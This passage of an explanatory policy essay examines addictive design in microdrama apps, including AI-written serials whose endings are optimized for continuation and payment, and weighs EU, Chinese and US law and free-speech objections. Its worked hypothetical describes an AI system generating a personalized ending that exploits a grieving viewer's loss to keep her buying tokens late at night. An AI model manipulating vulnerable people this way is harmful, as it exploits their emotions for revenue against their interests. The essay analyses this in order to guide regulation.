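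During the pause, a microdrama app should show a clear "stop here" button, not just a blank screen. The six-week trial that cut openings of distracting apps by 57% combined a short wait with an offer to cancel. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, who published it in 2023, found that people accepted the offer about 36% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, the offer had a larger effect than the wait. But the people in the trial had installed the tool themselves. Viewers who never asked for a pause may resent it, or switch to an app that doesn't have one.

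Time limits that people can easily dismiss do very little. In 2024 NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on internal TikTok documents about a default 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, who could enter a passcode to continue after reaching it. In the company's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, which were hard to override, cut use by 16%. Those participants were adults who set their own limits, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the size of the gap suggests that how easily people can dismiss a limit matters more than whether it exists.

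Strict limits can fail too. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell afterwards. Their data didn't show players' ages, so they could have missed a drop among children. Children can also get around the limits by borrowing an adult's account.

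Both measures cost the platform money, and in Bao's simulations the platform always lost more than viewers gained. A company that is the only one to adopt them also risks losing viewers to its competitors, which is an argument for a rule that applies to every company.

### Prices in real money

Chan also proposes showing the real cost of each episode and asking viewers to confirm the purchase. For the series described earlier, with 71 episodes left at 67 tokens each, the screen should show "Next episode $0.67, all remaining episodes $47.57". The total is needed because 67 cents alone seems trivial. Confirming every episode would also make viewers pause. They could avoid this by turning on automatic purchases, so the app would need to keep a running total in view.

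The consumer federation BEUC goes further in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which asks for prices in real currency, a ban on paid virtual currencies, and confirmation that the EU's 14-day right to cancel a purchase applies inside apps. Refunds for unused tokens would be especially useful for serials. A viewer could buy the largest package in Bao's data, at 37 cents an episode, stop after seven episodes, and pay $2.59 instead of $4.99. Viewers would not have to guess at the paywall how much they would watch. The company would lose the extra it charges on small packages and would probably raise its prices to compensate.

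Clearer prices do nothing for people on a free app, who pay only with their time.

### A visible ending, and a different target

Showing "episode 12 of 60" is easy and helps viewers plan their watching. It could also backfire, since someone who sees that only eight episodes remain may stay up to finish them. For AI-made serials, the count would be most useful if the app had to fix the length before taking the first payment, because the software could not then keep delaying the story's resolution while people kept watching. A company could still get round this by ending the series on a new mystery and selling a sequel.

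The most direct change would be to the tuning target. Chan suggests reconsidering how heavily recommendation systems reward viewing time and return visits. A studio could also keep continuation as its target but set a minimum for satisfaction, as suggested earlier.

Satisfaction data are expensive to collect, while the continuation rate is free. If 25% of viewers regret one ending and 30% regret another, a company needs about 1,250 survey answers for each ending to detect the difference four times out of five. If one viewer in 20 answers, that takes 25,000 viewers per ending. It is therefore more realistic to train a whole generator for satisfaction, using surveys about hundreds of series, than to optimize individual endings for it. This approach places no restriction on viewers that they could evade, but the company can still manipulate the survey.

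### EU law already in force

The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest online platforms assess and reduce the risks that their services create. The European Commission, which enforces it against them, has turned to addictive design this year:

- In February it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over features such as infinite scroll, which it said could push people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports a possible fine of up to 6% of ByteDance's global turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".
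- In July it made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram, and wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*.
- On November 6 it turned to what TikTok recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objects to a feed that shows people more and more of the same material, such as videos about sadness or isolation.

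Preliminary findings are accusations, and the companies can answer them before the Commission decides. The November case is the most relevant to a plot aimed at a lonely viewer, because it concerns the effects of repeatedly showing people videos that reinforce a mood. The Commission objects to the repetition, so it doesn't need to show that any single video is bad.

The DSA has a large gap for serials, however. It covers online platforms that store and publish material at their users' request. That includes TikTok, even when a studio posts clips there to attract customers, but probably not an app that shows only series it has commissioned or licensed. Regulators could end autoplay on a TikTok clip that leads viewers to a microdrama app without changing autoplay in the app itself.

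The DSA requires all but the smallest platforms that minors can use to provide them with a high level of safety. In July 2025, the Commission filled out this vague duty with more than 60 pages of guidelines (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). They recommend turning autoplay and push notifications off by default and giving children's stated preferences more weight than their behavior (Osborne Clarke, *Digital Regulation*). The second change would make story recommendations aim less at keeping children reading, but the guidelines are not binding.

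The AI Act applies to the software itself, whoever owns the app. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned an AI system if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort a person's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
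4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and has the same harm threshold.

The word "effect" matters for software that finds a trick on its own, because nobody needs to have intended to distort behavior. The word "purposefully" makes such software harder to cover, since a company would argue that an optimizer has no purposes. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. One late night and $10 are not significant harm on any natural reading. The Act's preamble does mention harms that build up over time, so a viewer who lost their savings in small payments would have a better case. Even then, somebody would have to show that the AI's techniques caused the spending, and the company owns the viewing logs that could provide the evidence.

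### What the EU has proposed

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace a 2005 directive, which already forbids misleading and aggressive selling, with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 countries. It covers traders in general, so it would close the gap that the DSA leaves for microdrama apps. It is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and national governments have to agree on it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the main articles, several of which would apply to serials:

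- Article 10 bans interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with a blacklist of specific tricks.
- Article 13 bans some personalized prices that are likely to harm minors or vulnerable people.
- Article 14 requires a real-money value for anything priced in a paid virtual currency.
- Article 35 allows the Commission to fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

Article 17 of the proposal deals with addictive design. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children, are the first to use that term in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the article would let adults turn off features that companies design to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably foresee will encourage it.

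The proposal's weak point is that users have to turn these features off themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group EDRi, reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that everybody clicks through. TikTok's 1.5-minute result supports this fear. But most of the people offered limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment kept using them, so many viewers might use a well-made switch. The proposal also bans interface design that undermines its rules, which should cover a switch hidden deep in the menus.

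The text also counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. This less conspicuous clause may matter more, because a free app that lured people into the next episode with a false preview could be breaking consumer law even if nobody had paid anything.

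The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would let children open their own accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms only from age 15. *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* (Dreyer) stresses that most of its 40-odd articles cover other matters, such as design duties for those services, online games, app stores and AI chatbots. A microdrama app is not on that list unless it counts as a video-sharing platform.

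### China

Chinese law regulates the story itself. Since June 2024, microdramas have needed a license or registration before going online. Under the 2024 rules, the regulator or its provincial offices review series that cost 300,000 yuan or more, and platforms review the cheaper ones. A typical AI title costs 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, so the platform that profits from it would normally review it. Reviewers look for forbidden content, which doesn't clearly include cliffhangers that are never resolved.

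Provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, address the problem more directly. They forbid algorithms that induce users of any age to become addicted or spend excessively, and they require an option to switch off personalization. Their definition of recommendation includes software that generates content. On paper, this is the strictest rule in any of the three jurisdictions, and it has no "significant harm" threshold. But it gives no test for distinguishing inducement to addiction from a good story, so its strength depends on how officials apply it.

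Two other sets of rules are narrower. Since September 2025, platforms have had to label AI-generated material, so viewers can learn how the pictures were made but not why they are seeing a particular ending. Regulations on minors, in force since 2024, require online video services to offer a minors' mode and to limit how much children can spend at once and in a day, depending on their age. Because these regulations cover only minors, they would not have protected the viewer of nearly 70 who spent 200,000 yuan.

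### The United States

American states have focused on children's feeds. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, restrict feeds that use a minor's data to choose what to show, unless a parent agrees. They also limit notifications at night.

Serials mostly fall outside both laws. The laws' definitions cover media that users generate or share, not a studio's own catalog. They also exempt an item that comes next in a preexisting sequence from the same source, such as episode 13 after episode 12. An ending that software writes on the spot for one child is arguably not part of a preexisting sequence, but the app's operator could still say that no user had shared it.

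Lawsuits can also address harm to adults. In March 2026, the jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google negligent in the design of products that allegedly induced compulsive use. The focus on design matters because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A company that generates its own serial would get little protection from that law because it made the content, so it would rely on the First Amendment. The verdict sets no precedent for other courts, and someone suing over a serial would still have to prove that its design caused an injury.

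The Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair or deceptive practices on the payment screen. In 2023 it made Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, pay $245 million over designs that led players into unwanted purchases.

### One serial under all these rules

Suppose an app releases a 60-episode AI-written serial that plays continuously and requires paid tokens from episode 11. When a model predicts that a viewer is about to leave, the app generates a new ending for that viewer. A woman whose mother has just died gets an episode 10 in which the heroine answers the phone and hears her dead mother. In episode 11, the call turns out to be a wrong number. The woman keeps buying small token packages until three in the morning.

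| Rule | Story | Recommendation system | Payment screen | Viewer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | No | Yes, on platforms that host others' videos | Only on such platforms | Partly |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Same test | Same test | Not directly |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Not the plot, but perhaps a false preview | Off switch for addictive features | Yes | Limits for advertising and pricing |
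| China: licensing | Yes | No | No | No |
| China: algorithm rules | Yes, if software generates it | Yes | Bans inducing excessive spending | Option to switch off personalization |
| New York and California feed laws | No | Minors only, with an exemption for sequences | No | Minors only |
| Negligence, as in *K.G.M.* | Doubtful | Yes | Untested | Untested |

Of the rules discussed here, only the AI Act could apply to the phone call itself in the EU today, and one bad night would probably not meet its threshold. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, requires a legal basis for using her viewing history to predict that she will leave. Under the Digital Fairness Act, she would see prices in euros and could turn off autoplay. She could also turn off the changing endings, but only if a regulator accepted that they are a "feature". A notification from the app saying "Her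 mother is alive" would be a claim about a product and easy to call misleading, whereas the same suggestion inside the story is fiction.

In China, reviewers license fixed scripts, so they couldn't approve a personal ending that is written only when someone is about to leave. The app would have to get a few endings approved in advance or drop the feature. The feed laws in New York and California would not help her because she is an adult.

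### The objection from free expression

People who oppose these rules say that holding an audience is what storytellers do. Patrick Grady of the think tank ITIF (2026) argues that if the Digital Fairness Act defines addictive features as those that lead to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, books and television might count as addictive too. Grady also says there is no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. That is roughly fair for short video, where the evidence is mostly correlational, but showing prices in dollars can be justified without clinical evidence.

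American courts take the free-speech objection seriously. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on selling violent video games to children and gave games the same protection as books. It compared them to choose-your-own-adventure stories, so a story doesn't lose protection because its plot changes for each reader. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can also be expression, but it did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. An optimizer that picks whichever ending keeps people watching looks much like such a feed, though it delivers a story rather than other people's posts.

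Most of the useful rules don't restrict the plot. Requirements to show prices in dollars, refund unused tokens, state the number of episodes and provide a working off switch apply equally to a revenge melodrama and a cookery show. Novelists don't lose any freedom when bookshops have to show prices. A ban on using signs of the audience's grief to choose an ending would also leave everyone free to write about grief.

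Rules about playback can also affect the work itself. A director could say that continuous play is part of the work, as it is in a film without an interval, and a forced pause mid-scene would change how the story feels. This is a good reason to prefer defaults that viewers can change over mandatory pauses. A limit on cliffhangers would be much worse, because an official would have to decide which endings were artistically justified. The danger is visible in China, where the office that could in principle stop a cruel trick at a paywall also decides which stories people may see.

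Personalized endings remain the hardest case, because the design feature is part of the plot itself. Without regulating the text, a rule could still require the app to tell readers that endings vary, offer everyone a common version, and record which ending it showed to whom and which measure it used to choose it. A reader might still prefer the ending chosen for them, but they would know that there was another one.
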